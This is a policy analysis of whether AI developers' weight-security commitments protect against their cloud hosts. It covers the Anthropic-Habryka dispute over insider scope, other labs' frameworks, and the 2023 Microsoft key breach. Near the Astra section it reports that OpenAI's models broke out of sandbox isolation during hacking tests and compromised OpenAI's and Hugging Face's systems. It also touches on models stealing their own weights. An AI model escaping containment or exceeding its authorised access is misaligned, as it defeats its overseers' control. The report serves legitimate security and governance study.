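*Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, is written for designers of the platforms on which AI models run. It treats companies that supply models as "platform users", who reduce the risk to their models by using the security services the platform provides. It takes its threat analysis unchanged from ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), which predates RAND's levels.

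ETSI's documents require ("shall") a platform to make it impossible for one tenant to reach another's content. They only recommend ("should") that each tenant manage its own encryption keys, which would keep the provider from reading stored weights.

The provisions that would restrain the operator's own staff are also a mix of requirements and recommendations. ETSI prohibits remote access with root privilege, the unlimited administrator rights that would be most useful to a rogue employee. It only recommends protecting logs against later changes, which a dishonest administrator would want to make, and watching for odd behaviour in privileged accounts. It requires isolated environments for processing models, to prevent unauthorised access and keep data intact. That wording is broad enough to cover the operator's staff, though the attached note mentions breaches between tenants and not the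 operator. ETSI covers confidential computing in informative annexes, which aren't binding.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) puts the duty to secure the model on its developer. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which uses "provider" to mean the company that supplies the model, not the one that supplies the computers. In the Code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models promise to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The list doesn't name states or the cloud company, so each developer decides whether to add them.

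The Code's more detailed measures apply to cloud companies only indirectly. They include background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, and confidential computing where appropriate. A hyperscaler's engineer with access to a lab's memory might count as a contractor, but only on a generous reading. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but as developers, so their commitments cover their own models, not those of the labs that rent from them.

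### Audits that begin with the operator's own rules

Most data centre operators already hold certificates under older, more general standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examined several of the most common. These include NIST's catalogue, the international standard ISO 27001 for managing information security, and SOC 2, a type of audit report on service companies. The analysis found that they work well in the settings they were designed for, but that none was designed for training AI models.

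The analysis covers data centres with a single tenant and a single owner. The operator and the tenant are the same company there, so the findings can't show how well the standards would protect a lab from a dishonest cloud provider. At least one gap also applies to rented machines. The Foundation warns that a compromise of the management plane, the systems administrators use to control a whole cluster, can spread to every machine. The management plane includes a small processor on each server's main board. Guo and Tomlinson explain that this processor lets administrators restart the machine, update its firmware and control how it starts up, independently of the operating system.

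On rented machines the provider normally controls the management plane. The Foundation recommends treating it as the most sensitive network in the building, isolating it, monitoring it where possible and vetting whoever supplies the firmware. These steps would hinder an intruder but do little against the provider's own managers, who would be responsible for carrying them out.

The Foundation complains that the standards don't fit AI hardware, but audits of this kind also assume that the company's managers are honest. Under ISO 27001 and SOC 2, management decides what the company's controls are, and an auditor checks whether the company has them and follows them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, takes a similar approach in its guidelines for auditing cloud providers that host AI systems. Under the first control, the provider establishes, approves and applies its own audit policy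 and reviews it at least once a year. An auditor may well catch careless managers or staff who ignore the rules, but managers who intend to break the rules are much harder to catch, because the auditor depends on them for a description of the system and much of the evidence.

Some parts of NIST's catalogue assume less trust in suppliers. According to its notes on network boundaries, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, shared commercial telecoms services may bring more risk "despite contract security provisions". Its control on supplier reviews covers foreign ownership, control or influence, which includes a state's hold over the supplier. A lab that applied both to its cloud company would have reason to ask who could give that company orders, though the catalogue lets the lab decide how often to ask.

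## Do Anthropic's security commitments cover its cloud providers' staff and executives?

Data centre standards largely leave each lab to decide which attackers it must withstand. Anthropic published its own list, and in late 2025 its staff and a critic publicly disagreed about whether the list covered the companies that host Claude. According to Anthropic's staff, the commitment protects the weights from a provider's technicians who have no authority over them, but not from theft ordered by the provider's executives. The policy's text only weakly supports excluding the executives. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, and the measures it now plans do not mention hosting companies.

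### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force during the dispute. Under it, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs stricter safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard. ASL-3 applies, for example, once a model could significantly help people with a basic science education to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic must then be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", or restrict the model's deployment and stop scaling up. Anthropic first deployed a model under ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

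Anthropic sorted attackers into two groups:

- In scope are hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- Out of scope are state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by recruiting an insider, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would add little to these attackers' ability to do harm.

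A footnote to "internal employees" narrows the commitment. Anthropic commits to robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. The commitment excludes insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights".

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, introduced the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by tricking the public version into ignoring its safeguards than by stealing the weights. It argued that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model would not change the risk much. ASL-3 security also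 applies to models that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but for those models the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally does not depend on theft.

Hosting appears under a separate heading, third-party environments. Anthropic must document how its models will meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Moving the weights to Amazon's machines therefore doesn't lower the standard, though Anthropic promised outsiders only a summary of the evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic also published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls, which is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic 2026). The item on cloud security concerns auditing cloud environments for misconfiguration. Such audits would help against Anthropic's own mistakes, but not against a cloud provider that deliberately sought access.

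### Habryka's argument

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude too, Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and had sent Anthropic much the same argument a month or two earlier. It has five steps:

1. Anthropic commits to withstand corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
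2. Customers can use Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and now in Microsoft's. The weights therefore seem to sit in many ordinary data centres, without the precautions of high-security government clouds.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order its espionage team to reach a machine that holds the weights. The team might alter the access logs, or redirect a new Claude deployment to a different machine. Anthropic probably has no cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own there, and it could not easily check the provider's.
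4. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could copy the weights from a running machine without much difficulty. Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which describes protections that most data centres lack.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against a group that it listed as in scope.

Habryka inferred where the weights are from where customers can buy Claude. This evidence is indirect, but his argument requires the weights to be in only one ordinary data centre. His claims about what a team could do with an executive's backing are weaker, because he had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's arrangements with its cloud providers. He also worried, with less confidence, that Microsoft's data centres are less secure than Amazon's or Google's and that ordinary criminals might now get in.

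He did not think a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies has an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, and that the executives would go to prison. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, a theft raised its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught was below 10 per cent. The expected gain would then be 3 per cent of the company's value, so even at a 10 per cent risk the theft would pay unless discovery wiped out more than 30 per cent of that value. Habryka cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case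 where a large company took such a risk for what he thought was a smaller prize. His calculation leaves out Hodak's point about prison, which the executives would face themselves while shareholders took most of the gain.

Habryka objected that Anthropic's policy committed it to one thing while it was doing another, and he wanted people to know how far they could rely on such documents. He did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, and he had long considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious.

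### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections extend to all of Anthropic's deployment environments, including cloud ones, and that Anthropic had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights, even with the backing of its senior executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. The two replies are compatible because Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere without claiming that they would stop a provider's senior executives.

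Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote more explicitly that the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve a theft, at least until AI is far more capable than today's. For ASL-3 models, he worried mainly about individual terrorists or small groups, and he thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that danger. He thought a theft by a hyperscaler would not add much to it, though it might with more capable models.

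This explanation fits the purpose of ASL-3. A company that already builds frontier models doesn't need Claude's weights to learn about weapons, and it has strong reasons not to share a stolen copy. Habryka agreed that leaving out major American competitors could be a sound decision, but objected that readers could not have learned about the exclusion from the policy.

### Can "insider" include someone at another company?

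Clinton's and Karnofsky's replies hold only if the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers people Anthropic does not employ. Karnofsky cited an insider-threat page from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported a broad definition of an insider. He argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them, and that a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted.

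The policy's text mostly favours the narrow definition:

- The footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees".
- Anthropic justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. That reasoning does not obviously carry over to the staff of three of the world's largest companies.
- Anthropic deals with hosts under third-party environments. In its baseline standard, ASL-2, it puts reviews of vendors under "supply chain" and the insider risk programme under "workforce".

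Habryka thought the broad definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had imagined. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that more of Anthropic's own staff than outsiders would meet the definition.

The two men turned out to be using different definitions of a sophisticated insider. The policy defines one by access to the systems that process weights, which would include a technician who can log in to the right server. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and he could not explain the policy's wording, even after asking around. On his definition, the commitments cover a partner's employee who can touch the machine but has no authority over the weights. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against such people, though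 he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

This clarification brings the technicians back under the commitment, but it also makes the executives harder to exclude from it. Habryka objected that the head of a cloud company presumably has no authorised access to a customer's weights. If so, the executive is not an insider, and theft by a team acting on the executive's orders looks like the corporate espionage that Anthropic promised to withstand. Karnofsky said that Habryka had misdescribed some of his views but chose not to go through them all, and they did not reach agreement.

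The table shows how the definitions sort the people who might reach the weights through a provider.

| Who tries to take the weights | If insiders are Anthropic's own staff | If insiders are all who can access the machines | If insiders are all who are authorised to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's engineer with authority over the weights | On neither list | Out of scope | Out of scope |
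| A provider's technician who can only reach the machines | On neither list | Out of scope | In scope, according to Karnofsky |
| A team acting on the orders of the provider's executives | In scope | Out of scope | Disputed |
| A criminal gang that breaks in through the provider | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| A state that targets Anthropic through the provider | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

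The narrow definition also has a gap, because neither list covers a lone Amazon engineer who copies the weights for personal reasons. Such a person is not an Anthropic employee and does not belong to a criminal group or corporate espionage team. The rule on third-party environments may be meant to fill this gap, but it refers back to the same lists. Engineers with authority over the weights are most likely to be found where the provider runs the model itself, as Amazon does on Bedrock.

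The broad definitions weaken protection against criminals too. One critic of the May 2025 change pointed out that hackers commonly take over insiders' accounts. If Anthropic's controls would not stop an engineer who can already reach the weights, they may not stop criminals who have stolen that engineer's login. Each provider employee who counts as a sophisticated insider adds another account that criminals could use this way.

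The definition hardly matters when the attacker is a state. Anthropic gives novel hacking and the compromise of insiders as examples of targeted state programmes, and a legal order to a provider would probably count as such a programme too.

Anthropic could have made a better case from a different exclusion, which covers about ten non-state actors with state-level resources. Google and Microsoft are rich enough and have researchers who find unknown software flaws. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also applies to them, since a company with its own frontier model gains little ability to do harm from a second one. Habryka considered and rejected this argument. He wrote that a provider would not need a novel attack to get into its own machines, and that counting Amazon and Google would push the number of such actors well past ten. Anthropic defined the group by its members' capabilities,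 so the method doesn't matter, but the objection about the number is fairer. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this exclusion in the exchange.

Anthropic may already have settled the question for its own purposes. Under version 2.2, if the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and aims to clarify the point in the next update. Karnofsky said he would advocate a clarification or revision.

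### The argument from Amazon's Nitro system

Another participant defended the hosts on technical grounds. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim that none of its employees can reach a customer's data. The participant argued that being near a server therefore doesn't give someone access to what it is processing, and offered Amazon as an example of any competently run cloud.

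If the claim is right, a data centre manager could not simply walk up to a machine and copy the weights. Habryka conceded this, but replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a mildly sophisticated team could read the weights from a typical rack while it was running Claude. He took Anthropic's paper on confidential inference as a sign that Anthropic did not think current data centres could resist such an attack.

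The Nitro argument is about employees who try to get around the company's controls. In Habryka's scenario, the company's leaders side with the thieves and might be able to order changes to those controls. Evidence about Amazon is also of little use for judging Google or Microsoft, whose designs the participant did not discuss.

### What the 2026 versions promise

Anthropic replaced the policy three months after the dispute. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said the reason was a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused while others carried on.

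For models that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". The table of these plans does not list attackers or mention the companies that host the models, so it does not establish who counts as an insider.

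RAND's SL4 appears in the same table, but only as a recommendation to the industry for more dangerous models, including those that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. One recommendation, which applies directly to hyperscalers that build their own models, is that security should be strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers who are bound by one "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Under such a regime, Google could host Claude as a trusted party because regulators were watching it. Without one, the recommendation gives Anthropic no reason to exempt Google.

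Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. The new version only partly weakens the commitments on weight security. Anthropic still promises measures at least as robust as before, but it now only hopes and expects that they will keep it highly protected against most attackers. Anthropic (2026) says this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that version 3.0 introduced, and adds that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

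Anthropic released four more versions by July. Its summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 describe clearer capability thresholds and more outside review of its risk assessments, but do not mention hosting partners. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, repeats the plan to maintain or improve ASL-3 and the recommendation about SL4.

Anthropic's roadmap has changed more on hosting than its policy has, mostly because Anthropic is taking over more of the work. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, which it said matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more "bare-metal" machines. These run the customer's software directly on the hardware, without the provider's hypervisor. That removes one way for a provider to read memory, but its technicians can still reach the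 hardware if the machine is in the provider's building. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its list of security improvements by July 2027.

Two of Anthropic's experimental projects are also relevant to the cloud provider. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic built a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks, but spent little effort on the matching physical controls. It plans to run inference in isolated environments soon. The other project checks that a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. This would help to expose a provider or intruder who had secretly altered the model, but it would not detect someone who copied the weights without changing them. In February Anthropic also considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, which comes closest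 to shutting the provider out, but it chose the other two projects.

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall dangers from its models and the measures against them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses the security of model weights among the measures for monitoring and blocking misaligned models inside Anthropic, where the concern is that the AI itself might steal the weights. A Risk Report could also explain how Anthropic satisfied itself about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic reserves the right to redact sensitive details about the organisations it works with, so that explanation may never be public.

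## What do other AI developers' policies say about the provider?

Habryka's argument about Amazon, Google and Microsoft relied on Anthropic's published list of the attackers it meant to withstand. Other developers' policies are much less specific. OpenAI, Google and Amazon describe attackers in broad terms, and none of them lists a company that hosts the weights. Meta's security tiers don't name any attackers.

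The omission doesn't show that these developers trust their hosts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires internal threat models of how an attacker could reach a frontier model. A cloud provider could well appear in those models, but outsiders can't check.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies. They include those of Microsoft and xAI, the company behind Grok, but none from a Chinese developer. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

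| Developer | Attackers named for weight security | Hosting company | RAND level cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "External and internal adversaries" | Not listed as an attacker | None |
| Google | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Not listed as an attacker | 2 (with additions), 3 and 4, as goals only |
| Amazon | "External and internal threats" | Not listed as an attacker | None |
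| Meta | None in its security tiers | Not mentioned in its security tiers | None in its security tiers |

Meta sorts models into three tiers by the risk they would pose without safeguards. For the High tier, it promises tighter access controls and protection against theft of the weights. For the more dangerous Critical tier, it promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its distinctions between states and other actors, and between skilled and unskilled ones, concern who might use a model to cause a catastrophe. Meta also promises to outline its defences against external and internal threats in the reports it publishes with new models, so more detail may appear there.

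### OpenAI: a developer that rents

OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity, so it has more reason than Google or Amazon to worry about a cloud provider's staff. Its framework requires security controls once a model reaches the High capability level, for example when it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The controls include data centre security, strict limits on who can access a model, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and outside audits.

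OpenAI also requires continuous vetting of suppliers. A cloud company would ordinarily count as a supplier, but the requirement appears in an item on the software supply chain, next to checks on code libraries. The framework aligns its controls with ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST's catalogue and FedRAMP. It therefore has the same weakness as audits that rely on managers to describe their own company honestly.

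OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU law, has a little more detail. Under insider threats, OpenAI lists screening and training for its "employees and contractors", which probably excludes the cloud provider's technicians. For data centers, it lists access controls and inspections but doesn't specify who carries them out. It lists encryption for weights in storage and in transit, but not while the model is running. OpenAI describes the list as incomplete, so it may do more.

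The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to name the attackers it intends to withstand. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code, so OpenAI may have named them in the full version. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique, asked OpenAI to discuss publicly which threats and actors it does and does not plan to withstand, citing Anthropic's policy as the inspiration. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, so it could add this discussion.

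### Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains no security standard for its highest capability level, Critical. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified one. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

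OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until late August while it tightened security on its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new requirements, such as stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and more barriers between risky work and the internet. OpenAI also strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

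In its September announcement, OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI did not discuss theft of the weights. Its protections against malicious users are mainly trained refusals, automatic checks on requests and account monitoring. An employee of the cloud provider who copied the weights would escape all of these, so OpenAI's case for release depends on security controls that it has described only briefly.

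Many of the new controls treat the model as a possible attacker. OpenAI adopted them after its own models, during tests of their hacking skills, broke out of isolation and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Guarding against the model may make labs rely more on their cloud providers. A lab contains a model by running its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that depends on the layers of software and hardware beneath it. On rented machines, the provider controls some of those layers. A lab that doesn't trust its provider with the weights could therefore still need the provider's help to contain the model.

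In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to require "inference providers", the services that host and run AI models, to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would give hosts a legal duty to keep intruders out, but it would do less to protect against a host's own management.

### Google: RAND's goals without its rules on hosting

Google is the only one of these four developers whose security tiers use RAND's scale. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level builds on RAND's SL2 by adding measures against insiders, whom SL2 leaves out, and well-resourced non-state groups. The measures may include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and exercises that simulate advanced hacking groups.

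Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, but it adds that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

According to a footnote, Google adopts RAND's security goals and principles but not the concrete measures RAND lists. RAND's rules on hosting are all concrete measures, so Google need not follow any of them for a model at level 3. However, Google's own description of level 3 includes measures to prevent "unilateral access", which would make it harder for a rogue employee to act alone.

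Google can also accept security below the recommended level, for instance if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Frontier Risk welcomed Security Level 2+ in its independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Google avoids much of the provider problem for its own models. When Gemini runs in a Google data centre, Google's management has no reason to steal the weights because the company already owns them. A technician who copies them is a Google insider, so the insider programme clearly applies. Intruders and governments remain threats. Google accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but considers a security level above 2+ probably unjustified, because defenders could adapt and tighter security would slow innovation.

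### Amazon: security built for every customer

Amazon's framework covers frontier models that Amazon develops, such as its Nova family. Amazon published it for the Paris AI summit, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) still used it in January 2026 to evaluate a Nova model. The framework has no separate security scale for weights. Amazon instead relies on the controls that already protect AWS and promises to build on them as its models become more dangerous.

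Since many of these controls apply across AWS, they should also help to protect a customer's weights. The appendix that lists them is therefore informative about how Anthropic's host treats its own staff:

- The people who build and run the data centres have no access to the software that runs there, and engineers have no privileged access to services they don't build or operate.
- Amazon checks employees' backgrounds as far as local law allows, and watches for unusual access to sensitive material.
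- It logs and films entry to its data centres and keeps the access records for at least ten years.

The first rule matters to the dispute over Anthropic's insiders because, if it works, a technician who can reach the machines can't simply log in and copy a model. The employees who matter most are then the engineers who operate the service. Amazon says no employee can access the machines behind several of its services, including its rented Nitro computers and its key-management service. Its list, which may be incomplete, does not include Bedrock, the service on which AWS runs Claude for customers. For other services, Amazon allows emergency access after checks and logs what the employee does.

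Amazon's leaders are in charge of all these controls and approve the safeguards for dangerous models. This makes sense for Nova, which Amazon owns and so has no reason to steal. But the same leaders also protect Claude, which belongs to a competitor, Anthropic, and the framework includes no way for customers to check on them.

### Hosting a rival's model

Google, Microsoft and SpaceX also host Claude while competing with it. Google's framework recommends security levels for the whole field, but its procedures are for Google's own models. If Claude reached the capability for which Google recommends level 4, the framework would not oblige Google to upgrade the data centre where Claude runs. Anthropic would have to ask for the upgrade and pay for it.

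A host that applied its own framework to customers' models would first have to evaluate them or rely on the customers' evaluations. Labs might not want this, because it would give a competitor a closer look at their unreleased work. That is a practical reason to leave the decision to the lab, but the lab needs enough information about the host's security to make it.

### Can a company with a licence be an attacker?

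A host may be entitled to hold the model, as Microsoft was with OpenAI's unreleased models in 2023. The terms of Microsoft's licence determine what it may do with any copy it holds. METR describes weight security as measures to prevent access by "unauthorized actors". A company with a licence is authorised, so it isn't an attacker under this definition.

A licence may cover only some models or uses, and it may expire. A licensee could keep a copy after the licence ends, use the weights to improve a competing model against the terms, or look at an unlicensed model stored in the same data centre. In the first two cases the licensee abuses access it was given, as an insider would. Labs usually restrict insiders' permissions and monitor them, but they have little power to do either inside another company. The lab has to rely mostly on the contract, and it may find it hard to discover a breach.

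A licence can also make theft less likely, because a company already allowed to use a model has little reason to steal it and would risk a valuable partnership by going beyond the terms. This reasoning would apply to Microsoft's handling of OpenAI's models as long as the licence was generous, but not to its handling of Claude unless Anthropic had granted it a similar right.

Licensing the weights, even to an honest partner, creates a second place from which others can steal them. If OpenAI licensed a model as capable as Astra, the security of the partner's copy would depend on the partner, because OpenAI's tighter controls would protect only its own copy.

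### What reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk treatment, which includes protecting the weights from theft, was 21 per cent. A developer that matched the highest score on every criterion in that category would have scored 54 per cent.

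The risk treatment score covers safeguards against misuse as well as weight security. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and they acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write. They complain that phrases such as "as appropriate" leave the important decisions to the developer, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise. This complaint applies directly to the question of the cloud provider.

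The law may encourage this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised to protect its weights from its cloud provider's management could be fined if the promise proved false, whereas it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate" security.

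## What do past breaches and insider cases show about trusting large cloud providers?

Developers' policies reveal so little about the companies that host their weights that outsiders must judge those companies mainly by past failures. In the best-documented case, a Chinese espionage group used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to read the email of senior US officials, and a customer noticed before Microsoft did. This is strong evidence that intruders can reach customers' data through a hyperscaler. There is much less public evidence about rogue employees, and it doesn't justify either confidence or alarm. The closest match to a theft of weights came in October 2026, when criminals broke into a cloud provider and used that access to reach an AI company's development machines.

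### How a key from 2016 opened customers' mail

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user to its other systems. The provider signs each token with a secret key, and its systems accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese state, broke into Microsoft Exchange Online in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs the attack. The Board was a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated serious cyber incidents.

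Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It postponed this because it had difficulty tightening the security of the consumer system. It replaced keys in that system by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alert to warn staff that an old key still worked.

The key should have worked only for consumer email. But at customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared list, and it had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell them apart. Its business email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which let Storm-0558 open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

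The group got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to avoid detection. The key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications.

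### The customer that noticed

The State Department's security team had written its own alert, known as Big Yellow Taxi, to flag unusual mailbox access. It went off several times on 16 June 2023. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had been wrong before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The alert used a detailed mailbox access log that Microsoft included only in a premium licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence.

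Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen a login or taken over someone's device, and did not work out until 26 June that they were forging tokens. It notified the Commerce Department on 23 June, and the first reports dated the theft of the department's data to 21 June. Logs later showed that the intruders had had access since at least 6 June. Commerce could not check this itself, because it had not paid for the detailed logs and Microsoft had not kept them.

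When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Its investigators had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary using a quantum computer. They found no evidence of a malicious insider and thought one unlikely, but Microsoft had no logs that could show how the key got out, so the lack of evidence does little to rule out an insider.

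In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had most likely leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not judge their own risk properly. The episode weakens the case for trusting a provider on the basis of a contract, because a customer noticed the breach first and Microsoft then left an inaccurate account of it in place for six months.

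### The Board's verdict and the other providers

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It said Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It argued that the old key would have been useless by 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys or had set up an alert for ageing ones. It was also troubled by a later intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in early 2024, in which a Russian state group got into the company's corporate email, source code and internal systems.

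The Board also asked other large providers how they protect logins. It found that they had strengthened their designs after Operation Aurora, a Chinese campaign in 2009 that hit Google and more than two dozen other companies.

- Google records each token it issues in a database where it can, so that it can reject a token it never issued. It replaces keys automatically where possible.
- AWS gives each customer's users their own keys and derives narrower signing keys from them. Each signed request authorises only one specific action.
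- Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair, which signs every request.

Any of these designs would have made Storm-0558's method much harder to use. But the Board based its comparison on the providers' own briefings and investigated only Microsoft in depth, so the comparison is better evidence that Microsoft had fallen behind on login security than that the other providers are secure overall.

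Of the Board's 25 recommendations, four bear most directly on a lab that rents machines:

1. Providers should replace keys often and automatically, store them in isolated systems, and limit the number of customers that any one key covers.
2. They should log all access to the systems that hold their most powerful keys, check the logs continuously for insiders as well as outsiders, and keep them for at least two years after a key expires.
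3. They should give customers free logs of all access to their business data, including the provider's own access, and keep these for at least six months.
4. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, should check every year which of the practices the government's major providers follow, and publish the results.

The third recommendation comes closest to treating the provider as a party the customer should watch. The Board otherwise treats providers as careless or unlucky, not as possible thieves. It also found that the government's existing security rules did not consistently require sound key management, so a provider could have met them and still been vulnerable to this kind of attack.

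### Microsoft's reforms

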